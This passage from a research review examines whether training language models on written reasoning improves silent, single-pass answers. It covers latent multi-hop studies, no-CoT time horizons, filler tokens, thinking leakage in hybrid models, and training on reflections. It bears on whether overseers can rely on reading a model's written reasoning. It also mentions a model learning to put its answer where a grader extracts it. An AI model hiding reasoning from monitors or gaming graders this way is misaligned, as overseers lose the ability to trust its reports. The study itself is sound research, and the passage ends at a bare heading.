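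In one appendix, they come closest to testing what the written steps contribute. They trained Llama on the full mixture, a mixture without the written solutions, and the separate facts alone. Without the written solutions, it did much worse at two-hop questions when allowed to write. Its direct answers stayed at chance in all three versions, so training on written steps brought no detectable benefit to silent answers here. But something else in the set-up was evidently blocking silent answers, so the written examples had little chance to help.

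### Where silent answers succeed

The failure depended on how the model had learned the facts. When Balesni and colleagues put the two facts about Russ in the same training document, one after the other, Llama answered some of the held-out questions without written steps. This is weaker evidence of reasoning than it looks because, as they point out, a shared document makes "Russ" directly predictive of "Showing", so the model can link the two names without going through Hay. Inserting facts about other couples between the two sentences lowered the score, and with ten other couples it fell to chance.

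Llama also succeeded without extra training when the prompt listed the two facts alongside facts about ten other couples. It didn't have to recall the facts, since attention could fetch both from the prompt.

The most convincing success came from mixing invented and real facts. Balesni and colleagues trained Llama on statements such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala" and then asked who created her favorite language. The model could know who created Scala from its original training. Across 17 sets of such facts, it recalled the invented ones more than 99% of the time and the real ones about 65% of the time. It answered the combined questions without written steps about 20% of the time, well above chance. If it needed the real fact to answer, it combined the two facts in a little under a third of the cases where it knew both. Because Nadia is invented, the model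 can't have memorized the answer, and it can't guess the answer from either half of the question alone.

Llama's extra training in this experiment contained no two-hop questions, written or direct. Whatever ability it used to combine the facts, it already had.

Balesni and colleagues suspect that the fully invented cases fail because the model has to learn the name "Hay" in two roles. From "Russ is married to Hay", it learns to produce the name, and from the sentence about Hay's birthplace, it learns to use the name as a cue for the birthplace. An internal representation that suits one role may not suit the other. The researchers say they can't explain why a single real fact makes such a difference.

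They warn that both successes and failures at silent reasoning can be spurious, which applies to most of the evidence in this section. A model may name Yoko Ono as the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" because her name so often appears with the song's title. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, try to avoid this by excluding questions whose first and last entities might have appeared together in training. The experiment with Nadia shows that models can sometimes combine facts silently, but anyone who had seen only the failure in the experiment with Russ and Hay might have concluded that they cannot, and that overseers could therefore rely on reading the written reasoning.

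### The cost of learning silent hops

A model can learn to chain invented facts silently if it trains on enough questions of that exact kind. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained small GPT-2-style networks from scratch on facts about 500 invented people, linked by 20 relations such as "teacher" and "instructor". The training data also included questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?", each followed only by its answer. Because the data contained no written steps, the results show what a model needs to learn silent reasoning directly. A task counted as learned once accuracy on new questions passed 80%.

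| Hops | Possible questions | Largest training set that failed | Smallest training set that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | none tested | 20,000 |
| 3 | 800,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| 4 | 16,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 |

Each extra hop required about ten times as many questions, which Yao, Du and colleagues describe as exponential growth. Three data points are too few to prove that, but another of their experiments suggests why the requirement rises. When they allowed only one relation in each of the first two hops, a network learned the four-hop task from 20,000 questions. It still had to chain four facts, but the number of possible relation sequences had dropped from 160,000 to 400. The extra questions therefore seem to be needed to cover the possible sequences, whose number multiplies by 20 with each hop. Starting with easier questions cut the four-hop requirement to 100,000,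 which was still more than three hops needed.

The networks also used more layers for more hops. In the four-hop network, patching in a different first bridge entity had its strongest effect in layer 1, a different second one mattered mainly in layers 2 and 3, and later ones mattered higher up. The network was looking up one person after another as the computation rose through the layers. Yao, Du and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the number of layers L needed for k hops:

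L ≥ k / (8pdH)

Here p is the number of bits of precision, d the width of the hidden state and H the number of attention heads per layer. The question gives the relations before the starting person, so the model has to carry information about them forward to the last few tokens. Attention can carry at most 4pdHL bits there, which must be enough to identify the overall mapping that the k relations produce. For some sets of relations, the number of possible mappings grows exponentially with k, so the number of bits has to grow in proportion to k. The proof assumes that the model's attention pattern doesn't depend on the starting person, and it covers the worst case, since other sets of relations allow shortcuts.

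This bound places almost no constraint on networks of realistic size. For GPT-2 Small, with a width of 768, 12 heads and 16-bit precision, 8pdH is about 1.2 million, so the theorem wouldn't require a second layer until a question had over a million hops. The patching experiment is much better evidence that a trained network uses its layers for successive hops.

The test questions in that experiment were new, but the network would have practised most of the facts in them as parts of other multi-hop questions. In *Compositional Generalization from Learned Skills via CoT Training*, Yao, Ren and colleagues (2025) set aside 5% of their facts, which their networks learned individually but never saw in a two-hop training question. A network trained on answers without written steps eventually learned new combinations of the practised facts, but it never learned to combine the set-aside facts, even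 after millions of training steps. Balesni and colleagues' models had also learned the facts behind the 243 held-out cases only individually, which may partly explain why the models failed.

Written steps help a great deal with this problem, as long as the model can write them. When Yao, Ren and colleagues trained the network to write the bridge entity before the answer, it got nearly every new combination of practised facts right within about 4,000 training steps, and it improved substantially on the unpractised ones. Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025), in *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, found the same benefit in 12-layer networks tested on entities that had never appeared in the multi-step training questions. On two-hop questions, networks trained with written steps scored 100% and those trained on answers alone scored 0%. The scores were 92% and 18% for putting three entities in order,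 and 96% and 91% for picking the largest or smallest of three. Both kinds of network failed on a harder task, finding the one entity that meets two conditions.

But both groups let the networks trained on written steps write those steps during the test. Their results therefore show that written reasoning generalizes better than direct answering, not that training on it improves direct answers. Yao, Ren and colleagues say that such training "internalizes" the steps, but in the mechanism they describe, the network finds the bridge entity, writes it, and reads it back for the second hop. The network still writes the intermediate step, so this is not internalization as defined earlier.

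In another test, which comes closer to silent answering, they put a mask token where the bridge entity would go and ran the input through the same eight layers twice. The network could then predict the right final answer without writing the bridge entity. This suggests that the weights contained both lookups, but that a single pass had no way to return the bridge entity to the lower layers. An ordinary silent test doesn't provide that second run. The training might still help within a single pass, because the network found the bridge entity for practised facts at layer 3 instead of layer 5. That leaves more layers for a second lookup, although the network normally does that lookup in its second pass.

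### How much large models can do silently

Large commercial models have trained on so much text that nobody can control which facts they have combined before. Researchers can still measure how well they answer at once. One common measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. To find it, researchers fit a curve such as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

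to a model's results. Here t is the time a person needs, p(t) is the model's success rate, β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon. When t equals h, the success rate is one half.

In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), Ward, Gould and Woodruff report silent horizons for 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks in mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other areas. They used prompts and output-format restrictions to stop the models from reasoning in writing. GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about three minutes. Silent horizons have doubled about every 373 days since 2019 (95% confidence interval 167 to 691 days). If the trend continues, they will reach about 25 minutes by 2030, or almost 10 minutes at the slow end of that interval.

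Human times were available for only some of the questions. For others, Ward and colleagues timed people in small trials, and Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the rest. The trend was about the same when they used only measured times. They also measured difficulty without human times, using the fewest tokens OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini needed to solve a question in any of eight attempts. By that measure GPT-5.5's horizon was about 1,500 tokens, and the doubling time was 437 days.

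An earlier estimate is similar. Greenblatt (2025), in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, put Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon on mathematics problems at 3.5 minutes, with a doubling time of nine months. The human times were the model's own estimates of how long a good high-school competitor would take.

These figures rank questions by the effort that a person or another model needs to answer them. They don't show that GPT-5.5 does three minutes of human-style thought, or 1,500 tokens of reasoning, in one pass. It may recall part of the answer, work on several parts in parallel or use a different method altogether. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that some of their questions test factual recall, but they regard their figures as a lower bound, because answering at once is unfamiliar to reasoning models and better prompts might improve the results.

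Models have also improved at answering multi-hop questions silently. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt built questions from real but unrelated facts, such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" The model has to recall that Tesla died at 86 and then that element 86 is radon. Each type of question had many possible answers, so always guessing the most common one would score below 5%.

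| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, best of the prompts tried | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4, no filler | 17% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4, filler counting to 300 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, no filler | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, filler counting to 300 | 60% | 34% |

On four-hop questions, every model scored at or near chance. The Gemini scores are less certain than the others because users can't switch off that model's reasoning. Greenblatt discouraged reasoning by writing the start of the model's reply, and counted any reply that came back with reasoning as wrong. This could make the scores too low. There is also a small chance that they are much too high, because the model may sometimes have reasoned without the service reporting it.

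Two variations suggest that these questions are hard because the model must recall one fact after another from its weights. Models did better at adding up several recalled numbers than at following a chain with the same number of facts. A model can recall the numbers in a sum in parallel, which fits the pattern among the tasks that internalize well. When Greenblatt put tables of all the relevant facts in the prompt and repeated the question and the tables, Claude Opus 4.5 answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly, and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. So it could follow a chain in a single pass when it didn't have to recall the facts from its weights. Llama likewise did better when the facts about Russ and Hay were in the prompt.

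### Repeating the question

Repeating the problem also raises silent scores. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, repeating it five times raised Claude Opus 4.5 from 45% to 51% on competition mathematics, the same gain as counting to 300. The kind of filler made little difference. Rows of dots gave 50%, and 300 words of lorem ipsum, a meaningless Latin placeholder text, gave 51%.

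Greenblatt tried to rule out memorized answers. On well-known competition sets, Opus 4.5 silently got 80% to 90% of problems right regardless of their difficulty, which suggests that it remembered the answers. Greenblatt therefore collected 907 problems, mostly from easier or more obscure contests, and on these the success rate fell steadily as difficulty increased. Some of these problems may also have been in the training data.

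Generated arithmetic expressions avoid the problem, and the gains there vary widely between models:

| Model | Question once | Question 10 times | Filler, counting to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2% | 68.3% | 31.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8% | 59.8% | 58.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 33.3% | 26.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 16.7% | 17.2% | 18.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.8% | 14.2% | 14.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 15.7% | 13.5% | 14.2% |

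Gemini may have done worse with filler more because its reasoning is hard to suppress than because the filler did harm. DeepSeek V3's small gains could be due to chance, but Brauer and colleagues found that a row of dots nearly doubled the same model's score on small systems of equations. Whether a model can use the extra positions evidently depends on the task as well as the model. Greenblatt suspects that models start to benefit from repeats once they pass a certain level of ability, and that the gain is then fairly constant, equivalent to a time horizon about 1.3 times as long.

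### Asking for a justification afterwards

A model can also answer better without written steps if the prompt asks it to explain its answer afterwards. Sin, Bhardwaj and Poria (2026, *Post-Reasoning*) told models to state the final answer immediately and then justify it. The justification comes too late to influence the answer, and the user can cut it off. Across 13 models and nine benchmarks, this prompt gave higher accuracy than a plain request for the answer in 99 of 117 comparisons.

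The average relative improvement was 15.6%, but many of the scores started low, so the absolute gains were smaller than this suggests. On one set of competition problems, Llama 3.1 8B more than doubled its score, from 4.4% to 10.7%. The benefit was smaller on GSM8K, the school word problems from the previous section, where only six of the ten open models improved.

Sin and colleagues argue that a model prepares for later text while it processes earlier text, so having to justify an answer changes how it computes that answer. To test whether any extra instruction would have the same effect, they also asked for a summary or a confidence rating after the answer. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, average accuracy was 32.6% with a summary, 34.5% with a confidence rating and 35.9% with a justification. The order was the same on two other benchmarks. The differences are small,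 but they suggest that the type of follow-up matters.

They then trained ten open models on justifications for about 3,500 mathematics problems. With x for the question, y for the answer and c_1, …, c_T for the tokens of the justification, the loss was

L = −Σ_i log P_θ(c_i | x, y, c_1, …, c_(i−1))

The loss excludes the answer, so training never directly rewards a correct one. Training can still change how the model answers, because the justification tokens depend on the hidden states of the question and the answer, and training adjusts the weights that produce those states. The trained models beat plain direct answering in 91% of comparisons. They also beat untrained models given the same instruction in 73%, though usually by less than two percentage points.

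This is the most direct evidence in this section that training on written reasoning can improve answers given before any reasoning. However, the models probably learned little new reasoning from the text. Mistral Small scored 45.2% on GPQA after training on justifications it had written itself, but only 36.4% after training on a stronger model's justifications. Without this training, it scored 37.8% when asked for a plain answer and 40.2% when asked to justify its answer. If it had learned better reasoning from the text, the stronger model's justifications should have helped at least as much as its own.

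### Whether training on written reasoning is the cause

When a large commercial model answers well without written steps, training on written reasoning may not be the reason. Newer models tend to differ from older ones in size, in the amount and quality of their training data, and in many details that companies don't publish, and any of these differences could improve silent answering. All of these models have also been trained on many worked solutions in ordinary text, so there is no version trained without written reasoning to compare them with.

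The trends are only indirect evidence, and they don't favour a large effect. Ward and colleagues compare their doubling time of 373 days with one of 182 days for software tasks on which models could reason in writing. The two trends separated after GPT-4, and Ward and colleagues conclude that most of the progress since then has come from written reasoning. If practice at written reasoning carried over fully to silent answers, the trends should have stayed closer together. In the arithmetic results above, GPT-5.1, which OpenAI trained to reason at length, did no better silently than GPT-4.1, which has no separate reasoning mode. But the two trends are based on different tasks, and the two models differ in many other ways.

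A controlled comparison would train three copies of one model. The first would train on a set of questions with written steps and answers, and the second on the same questions with answers only. The third would train on the same questions and answers, but with steps of the same length taken from other questions, to show whether any benefit came from the content of the steps. All three would also need the same short practice at answering directly, on unrelated questions, since the first copy might otherwise do badly just because it had never seen the format. Each copy would then answer new questions silently, including some that combine facts or operations it had only practised separately. If the first copy did better than the other two, the written steps would be the cause.

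To detect an effect in either direction, the test needs a task on which models trained on answers alone score well above chance but well below 100%. Balesni and colleagues' comparison of training mixtures was close to the right design, but models scored at chance with every mixture. Two studies, by Yao, Ren and colleagues and by Pengmei and colleagues, compared training on written steps with training on bare answers, but let only one of the two groups of models write steps during the test. Sin and colleagues tested answers given before the reasoning, but did not include models trained on the same 3,500 problems with answers alone.

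## Why scores with thinking switched off can mislead

Hybrid models seem to make it easy to test for transfer, because the same weights can answer with thinking on or off. In Alibaba's Qwen3 models, the template switches thinking off by inserting the empty thinking block described earlier, so the model starts where its thinking would have ended. If training raises the score in this mode, the model seems to have learned to do without the thinking.

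But the empty block controls only how the reply starts, and models can still reason in the text that follows. The evaluations in *Balancing Reference Guidance and Free Generation in Trajectory Rollouts for Reasoning RL* (2026), for instance, disable thinking but allow replies of up to 16,384 tokens. In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025), Wang, Yang and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B the 2024 problems from AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition. With thinking off, it solved 24% of them and wrote about 4,060 tokens per reply. An older Qwen model with no thinking mode solved 7% and wrote 1,730. They call what they found "implicit reasoning", but they mean visible reasoning outside the thinking block, which is not implicit chain-of-thought as defined earlier.

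They also ran an experiment that shows how easily this can be mistaken for transfer. They trained one copy of a 7-billion-parameter model on short solutions only, and another on a mixture of short solutions and long thinking. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the first copy scored 53%, while the second scored 77% with thinking off. But the second copy's replies averaged 2,971 tokens, compared with 430 for the first, and they contained 64,622 words such as "wait" and "hmm", while the first copy's contained none. The 24-point difference therefore doesn't show that practice at long reasoning improved direct answers.

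Some training methods encourage models to reason at length in their replies even when thinking is switched off. To save compute, developers may give a higher reward for a correct reply without thinking, and identify such replies by their first token. Gan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking*, examined AutoThink, a model trained this way. After its first stage of training, its "non-thinking" replies to AIME problems averaged 10,845 tokens and its thinking replies 11,976. They propose limiting the length of non-thinking replies to each question to twice the average length of the solutions the model writes after thinking about it. This discourages long deliberation but leaves room for a full written solution.

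### Reinforcement learning with thinking off

*The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, by Zhu, Liu and colleagues, examines the problem in the most detail. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, keeping thinking off in both training and testing. For each training question, the model wrote five replies, and training made the correct ones more likely and the wrong ones less likely. The reward depended only on the final answer. They then tested the models on 90 AIME problems, allowing up to 32,768 tokens per reply.

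The 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 0.17 to 0.43. Its replies grew from 2,700 to 7,200 tokens, and the average number of reflection words, such as "wait" or "let me check", rose from 1.3 to 13.0. The smaller models changed in the same direction. Before training, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.74 with thinking on, well above the trained model's 0.43.

Zhu and colleagues call this thinking leakage: the model draws on its existing thinking mode instead of learning to reason better without it. To measure how closely a reply y resembles thinking, they used the original model as a judge:

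LLR(y) = (1/|y|) · Σ_t [log π_0(y_t | thinking on, y_<t) − log π_0(y_t | thinking off, y_<t)]

Here |y| is the number of tokens in the reply, and π_0 is the probability that the original model assigns to token y_t given the tokens before it. The score is positive if the reply is more likely inside an open thinking block than after an empty one. The think win rate is the chance that a random reply from the trained model scores higher than a random reply from the original model with thinking off. It is 50% before training by definition, and after training it was 94% for the largest model, 86% for the middle one and 84% for the smallest.

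The other measure uses hidden states. The researchers took a fixed set of replies, ran them through a model and averaged the hidden states at a middle layer. Write v for the difference that switching thinking on makes to this average in the original model, and δ for the difference that training makes with thinking off. The activation shift is

α = ⟨δ, v⟩ / ‖v‖²

where ⟨δ, v⟩ multiplies the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results, and ‖v‖ is the length of v. If v were (2, 0) and δ were (1, 1), α would be 2/4 = 0.5, meaning that training had moved the model half as far in the thinking direction as switching thinking on would. The other half of δ, at right angles to v, doesn't count. For the largest model α reached 0.56, but the sideways movement was about as large (0.58 times the length of v), so training also changed things that this measure ignores. Because the text was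 the same in every run, longer replies can't explain the shift.

### Does the thinking mode cause the gain?

A model could learn something new and come to resemble its thinking mode as a side effect, so Zhu and colleagues intervened on the largest model in several ways. They tested models with weights W_0 + c·ΔW, where W_0 is the original weights and ΔW is the change made by training. This exaggerates the change without further training.

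| Multiplier c | Accuracy | Tokens per reply | Replies with a closing marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 7,700 | 0% |
| 1.5 | 0.57 | 10,500 | 6% |
| 2 | 0.69 | 14,200 | 19% |
| 3 | 0.72 | 19,200 | 51% |
| 4 | 0.61 | 24,700 | 54% |

Accuracy approached but never passed 0.74, the original model's accuracy in thinking mode, then fell as more replies ran out of tokens. The exaggerated models also began to write the marker that closes a thinking block, even though the template had already closed it. The original model never wrote this marker in 1,260 replies with thinking off. The marker typically appeared 91% of the way through the reply, almost exactly where it appears in thinking mode, and was followed by a clean solution.

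An early checkpoint gives even stronger evidence. After 15 training steps, accuracy had barely moved, at 0.19. Multiplying that small update by seven raised it to 0.68. The training could have pointed the model towards an ability it already had, since 15 steps can hardly have taught it that much mathematics. The researchers chose the multipliers using the same 90 problems, so the peak scores are probably somewhat inflated.

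Next they exchanged part of the hidden states between the trained and original models, a form of activation patching. At each layer they picked out eight directions, using only the original model. These were v and the seven directions that captured most of the remaining difference between thinking on and thinking off. While one model wrote a reply, the other processed the same tokens, and at every layer but the last the researchers replaced the writer's component along those eight directions:

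h_writer ← h_writer + QQᵀ(h_other − h_writer)

The columns of Q are the eight directions, and QQᵀ keeps only the part of the difference that lies along them. The rest of the 4,096-dimensional hidden state is unchanged. For comparison, they did the same with eight random directions and with the eight directions along which the original model's hidden states vary most when thinking is off.

| Directions exchanged | Gain removed from the trained model | Gain transferred to the original model |
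|---|---|---|
| Eight thinking directions | 75% | 50% |
| Eight directions of greatest variation | 22% | 25% |
| Eight random directions | −3% | 10% |

In this experiment, the trained model's accuracy was 0.411 and the original's was 0.189. Putting the original's thinking component into the trained model lowered its accuracy to 0.244, which removed 75% of the gain, and reduced reflection words from 13.0 to 3.9 per reply. The reverse exchange raised the original's accuracy to 0.300 and lengthened its replies from 2,700 to 4,500 tokens. Exchanging v alone removed only 22% of the gain, so the difference between the modes doesn't lie along a single direction. Random directions transferred 10% of the gain, but with 180 replies per condition that is only four extra correct answers, which could be chance, while the 75% is well outside that range.

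The remaining quarter of the gain is not evidence of silent reasoning either, because extra writing could explain it. After the exchange, the trained model still wrote 4,200 tokens per reply, 1,500 more than the original model.

Finally, the researchers looked for the attention heads that carry the signal that thinking is off. Only seven of the 1,152 heads in the largest model gave at least a tenth of their attention to the empty block. When the researchers blocked the 5% of heads that attended to it most from doing so, the original model's α rose from 0 to 0.78, compared with 0.03 for the same number of random heads. They then copied the output of single heads from the trained model into the original. One head in layer 18, which gives a quarter of its attention to the empty block, reproduced 44% of the activation shift. Training seems to have weakened the effect of the off switch. This part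 of the study used recorded text and measured hidden states and next-token predictions, not accuracy, so it doesn't show directly how much of the gain depends on these heads.

A reward for correct answers can do this because correct replies tend to resemble thinking more than wrong ones do. Zhu and colleagues found a difference of 3 percentile points among replies to the same question. The difference is small, but training acts on it repeatedly. A single update based on these rewards changed α by +0.0075, compared with −0.0022 when the rewards were shuffled among the five replies.

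### How much of the gain is leakage

Liu and Honavar (2026), in *Thinking Leakage*, reached a similar conclusion with three hybrid models and three training methods: reinforcement learning, imitation of written reasoning, and a form of self-distillation. They found the direction in hidden-state space that leads from thinking off to thinking on, then pushed each trained model back along it by the distance that training had moved it. The share of the gain that this removed is

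λ = (A_trained − A_pushed back) / (A_trained − A_original)

where A is accuracy on 120 competition problems. For the nine checkpoints that had improved and moved towards thinking, λ ranged from 42% to 79%. Two other checkpoints had become worse and moved away from thinking. The same procedure pushed these towards thinking, and their accuracy rose, so the intervention does not simply damage models.

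As a control, Liu and Honavar used the direction that leads towards the clean solutions a model writes after thinking. Pushing the original Qwen3-8B along this direction cut the length of its replies by about half, from 4,268 to 2,057 tokens, and accuracy fell from 0.178 to 0.159. The replies read as if the thinking had already been done, but there was no sign that the model had done any of it silently.

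Leakage doesn't explain all of the improvement from training. When Zhu and colleagues pushed the original model towards thinking until it used about as many reflection words as the trained model, it scored only 0.29, while the trained model scored 0.43. Liu and Honavar also found that trained models gained more accuracy per reflection word than models that were only pushed towards thinking. Training may have made the models' written reasoning more efficient, rather than teaching them to reason silently.

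Reply length is not a sufficient test for leakage either. In Liu and Honavar's experiments, reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of MiniCPM4.1-8B from 0.18 to 0.44. Its average reply shortened from 10,268 to 8,812 tokens, even though the density of reflection words almost doubled. Repetition had inflated the earlier average, because nearly a third of the original model's replies had got stuck in it.

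### One checkpoint with opposite results

A score with thinking off can also mislead about whether training helped. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) reports AIME 2024 results for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model before and after reinforcement learning. With thinking off and greedy decoding, which always picks the highest-scoring token, accuracy rose from 10.0% to 26.7%. With thinking on, it fell from 45.8% to 22.2%.

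AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the gain under greedy decoding comes from five problems. Verma attributes it mostly to how the test extracted an answer from a single attempt. A model that learns to put its answer where the grader extracts it can score higher without reasoning any better. The thinking result averages several runs and is more reliable. Greedy decoding alone probably didn't cause the reversal. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026), greedy decoding raised GSM8K scores by about three points compared with random sampling, and scores improved over training with both methods.

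The loss isn't inevitable. Lighter training methods did not clearly reduce the 14-billion-parameter model's thinking score, and a 32-billion-parameter model gained about five points. But anyone who had tested the 14-billion-parameter model only with thinking off would have reported that it had improved.

### Limiting the reply to the answer

In the leakage studies, models write their reasoning in the reply instead of the thinking block. This isn't evidence for or against silent reasoning. Training might also have improved what the model can work out before it writes anything, but a score achieved with 7,000 tokens of written reasoning can't show whether it did.

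An answer-only limit can show whether a trained model's advantage depends on writing out its reasoning. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a few tokens are enough. The experimenter starts each reply with "Answer:", stops it after the number, and compares the original and trained models under the same limit. If the trained model's advantage disappears, it depended on writing. If some of the advantage remains, training has improved silent answers, although the model may not be using the written procedure or checking its work. Zhu and colleagues allowed 32,768 tokens in every evaluation, so their results don't show which is the case.

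A low token limit is not enough by itself to test silent reasoning. If a model begins to write out its working and the limit cuts it off, the grader finds no answer and marks it wrong, even if the model could have answered correctly without writing anything out. Starting the reply for the model makes this less likely, as do the answer-only examples that Baherwani and colleagues used. The problems also need to be easier than AIME, where contestants have an average of 12 minutes per problem. Ward and colleagues put even GPT-5.5's silent horizon at about three minutes, so an 8-billion-parameter model would probably score near zero both before and after training, and the comparison would not show whether training had improved its silent reasoning.

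## What training on written checks changes in a model

After training, the models in the leakage studies wrote "wait" and "let me check" more often, and they also got more answers right. Several groups have tested whether the extra checking caused the improvement, either by scoring a model's first answer separately from what it writes afterwards or by training models on checks and then switching the checks off. They found that training on checks often improves first answers, even when the checks correct few mistakes. It is harder to tell whether the models have begun to check their work internally.

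### What models do after their first answer

*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined eight reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. Each model wrote 3,427 replies to problems from five mathematics benchmarks. Another language model marked every line that gave an answer, and human reviewers agreed with about 94% of the marks they checked. Kang and colleagues call the text between consecutive answers a reflection.

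Over 90% of reflections confirmed the answer the model already had, whether it was right or wrong. In most models, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Magistral Small, for example, wrote an average of 9,465 tokens up to its first answer and 6,477 more after it, and the extra text raised its accuracy from 82.0% to 85.0%. The eight models gained between about 1.5 and 3.5 points. The gains were larger on one set of olympiad problems, where Magistral gained 8.6 points.

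The models also reflected most on the problem sets where their first answers were most often right. Qwen3-8B averaged 6.9 answers per reply on MATH500, where its first answer was right 92% of the time, but only 3.7 on the 2025 AIME problems, where its first answer was right 68% of the time.

*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in 15,282 pieces of reasoning from 15 models. Training models to think at length made them correct themselves, test hypotheses and admit uncertainty more often, but well-calibrated confidence was more closely associated with right answers than these behaviours were. Often, admitting uncertainty had no association with correctness, or a negative one. But models probably express more doubt about problems they find hard, so these correlations don't show that expressing doubt does harm.

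### More reflection in the training data

Kang and colleagues tested whether training on reflection is wasteful if reflection rarely changes an answer. They took solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B that stated the right answer more than six times, cut them at the first, second, and so on up to the sixth answer, and had the original model finish the reply from there. This gave six training sets of 28 million tokens each. The set cut at the first answer had 6,754 problems, with about 4,100 tokens per solution, and the set cut at the sixth had 3,405, with about 8,200.

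They then trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on each set. The table gives the average gain, in percentage points, from training on solutions cut at the sixth answer instead of the first.

| Who wrote the training solutions | Total gain | From better first answers | From later corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.05 | 3.75 | 0.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.8 | 2.65 | 1.15 |

The models did better with more reflection even though they had been trained on only half as many problems. With Qwen3-8B's solutions, they used about as many tokens as before to reach their first answer, but wrote 5,636 more after it. Reinforcement learning had a similar effect in two other models. A 7-billion-parameter model gained 7.7 points from better first answers and 0.1 from reflection. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the corresponding gains were 4.6 and 0.3 points.

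These experiments don't show that practice at written checks teaches a model to catch its mistakes silently, because the first answer comes after a written derivation that often runs to thousands of tokens, and the model can check intermediate steps there. If it writes "wait, that should be 14" halfway through, Kang and colleagues count this as part of the first try, because they only count text after a complete answer as reflection. The derivations didn't get longer, so the models probably weren't writing many more of these checks, but they may have been writing better ones.

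Kang and colleagues suggest that reflections expose a model to more ways of solving each problem. Another of their experiments gives evidence against the idea that the models were learning to catch mistakes. They found about 6,000 problems for which Qwen3-8B had written one solution that corrected a wrong answer and another that only confirmed a right one. They then varied the share of correcting solutions in the training data from 0% to 100%. If models learn to check by seeing mistakes caught, a larger share should have helped more. Llama's accuracy was 26.9% when it was trained on no correcting solutions and 26.6% when it was trained only on them. At every share, a wrong answer was followed by a right one on the next try only about 4% to 6% of the time. However, the correcting solutions also gave the models wrong answers to imitate, which may have offset some of the benefit.

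A cleaner test would use two training sets with the same problems and number of tokens, changing only what follows the first answer. One set would add a complete second solution by another method, without comparing the two. The other would add a line-by-line check of the original solution, with no new method. If the benefit comes from seeing more methods, the alternative solutions should produce most of it. If the line-by-line checks worked better, practice at checking would be the more likely cause. The experimenter would still have to test the models without written steps to find out whether they had learned to check their work silently.

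### Putting mistakes into the training data

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) controlled the mistakes directly in an earlier study, *Physics of Language Models*. They trained models from scratch on computer-generated word problems about quantities such as the number of backpacks in a school. Each quantity depends on others, and all the arithmetic is modulo 23, so the calculations are easy and the difficulty is doing them in a workable order. The most common mistake is to start on a quantity before working out the ones it depends on.

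Ye and colleagues inserted mistakes, each followed by a correction, into the training solutions at a fixed rate. A solution would name a quantity that couldn't be computed yet, give a marker meaning "go back", and then name one that could. They compared models trained on these solutions with models trained on the same number of tokens of error-free solutions. The second group saw more problems, because error-free solutions are shorter. The training problems needed at most 15 operations, and the hardest problems in one test needed 23. On those hardest problems, inserting mistakes at a rate of 50% raised accuracy from 78% to about 94%.

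The models did not pick up a habit of making mistakes. Models trained with a 20% error rate went back to retry a step fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average, and models trained with a 50% rate did so two to four times on long problems. The inserted mistakes were spread over many unsuitable quantities, so the most likely continuation was usually still a suitable one. Leaving the mistaken text out of the loss reduced retries at the 50% rate and made little difference to accuracy.

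These figures don't show whether the models corrected more mistakes or made fewer. With a 20% error rate, accuracy on the hardest problems rose by about 14 points in one version of the test. If each additional correct answer took one retry, that would average only 0.14 retries per problem, which is compatible with an average below 0.3. Blocking the "go back" marker during the test would separate the two explanations, because any remaining advantage would have to come from better first attempts.

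Another experiment suggests that the models learned about the order of steps as well as about correction. Ye and colleagues replaced the real mistakes with fake ones, by naming a later step from the same solution and then going back. Some of these steps weren't mistakes, because the model could already have computed them. At a 10% rate, models trained on fake mistakes averaged 95.5% accuracy, compared with 94.9% for real mistakes and 91.8% for error-free solutions. At a 50% rate, however, accuracy with fake mistakes fell to 74.6%. They think the fake mistakes teach a model not to skip ahead.

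Adding this ability after pretraining was harder. Ye and colleagues took models that had trained only on error-free solutions and used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights, to teach them from solutions with a 20% mistake rate. Average accuracy ended between 85.2% and 92.9%, depending on the settings, which was at best about a point above where it started. Updating all the weights with as many tokens as the original pretraining used raised average accuracy to 96.9%.

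They concluded that correcting errors requires large changes to a model's weights. This may not apply to today's general models, which are trained on much more varied text than these artificial problems. In the leakage experiments, scaling up the weight change from 15 training steps was enough to bring out long, reflective reasoning. Light training can evidently strengthen an ability a model already has, even if it can't create one.

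### Signs of a mistake that the model does not use

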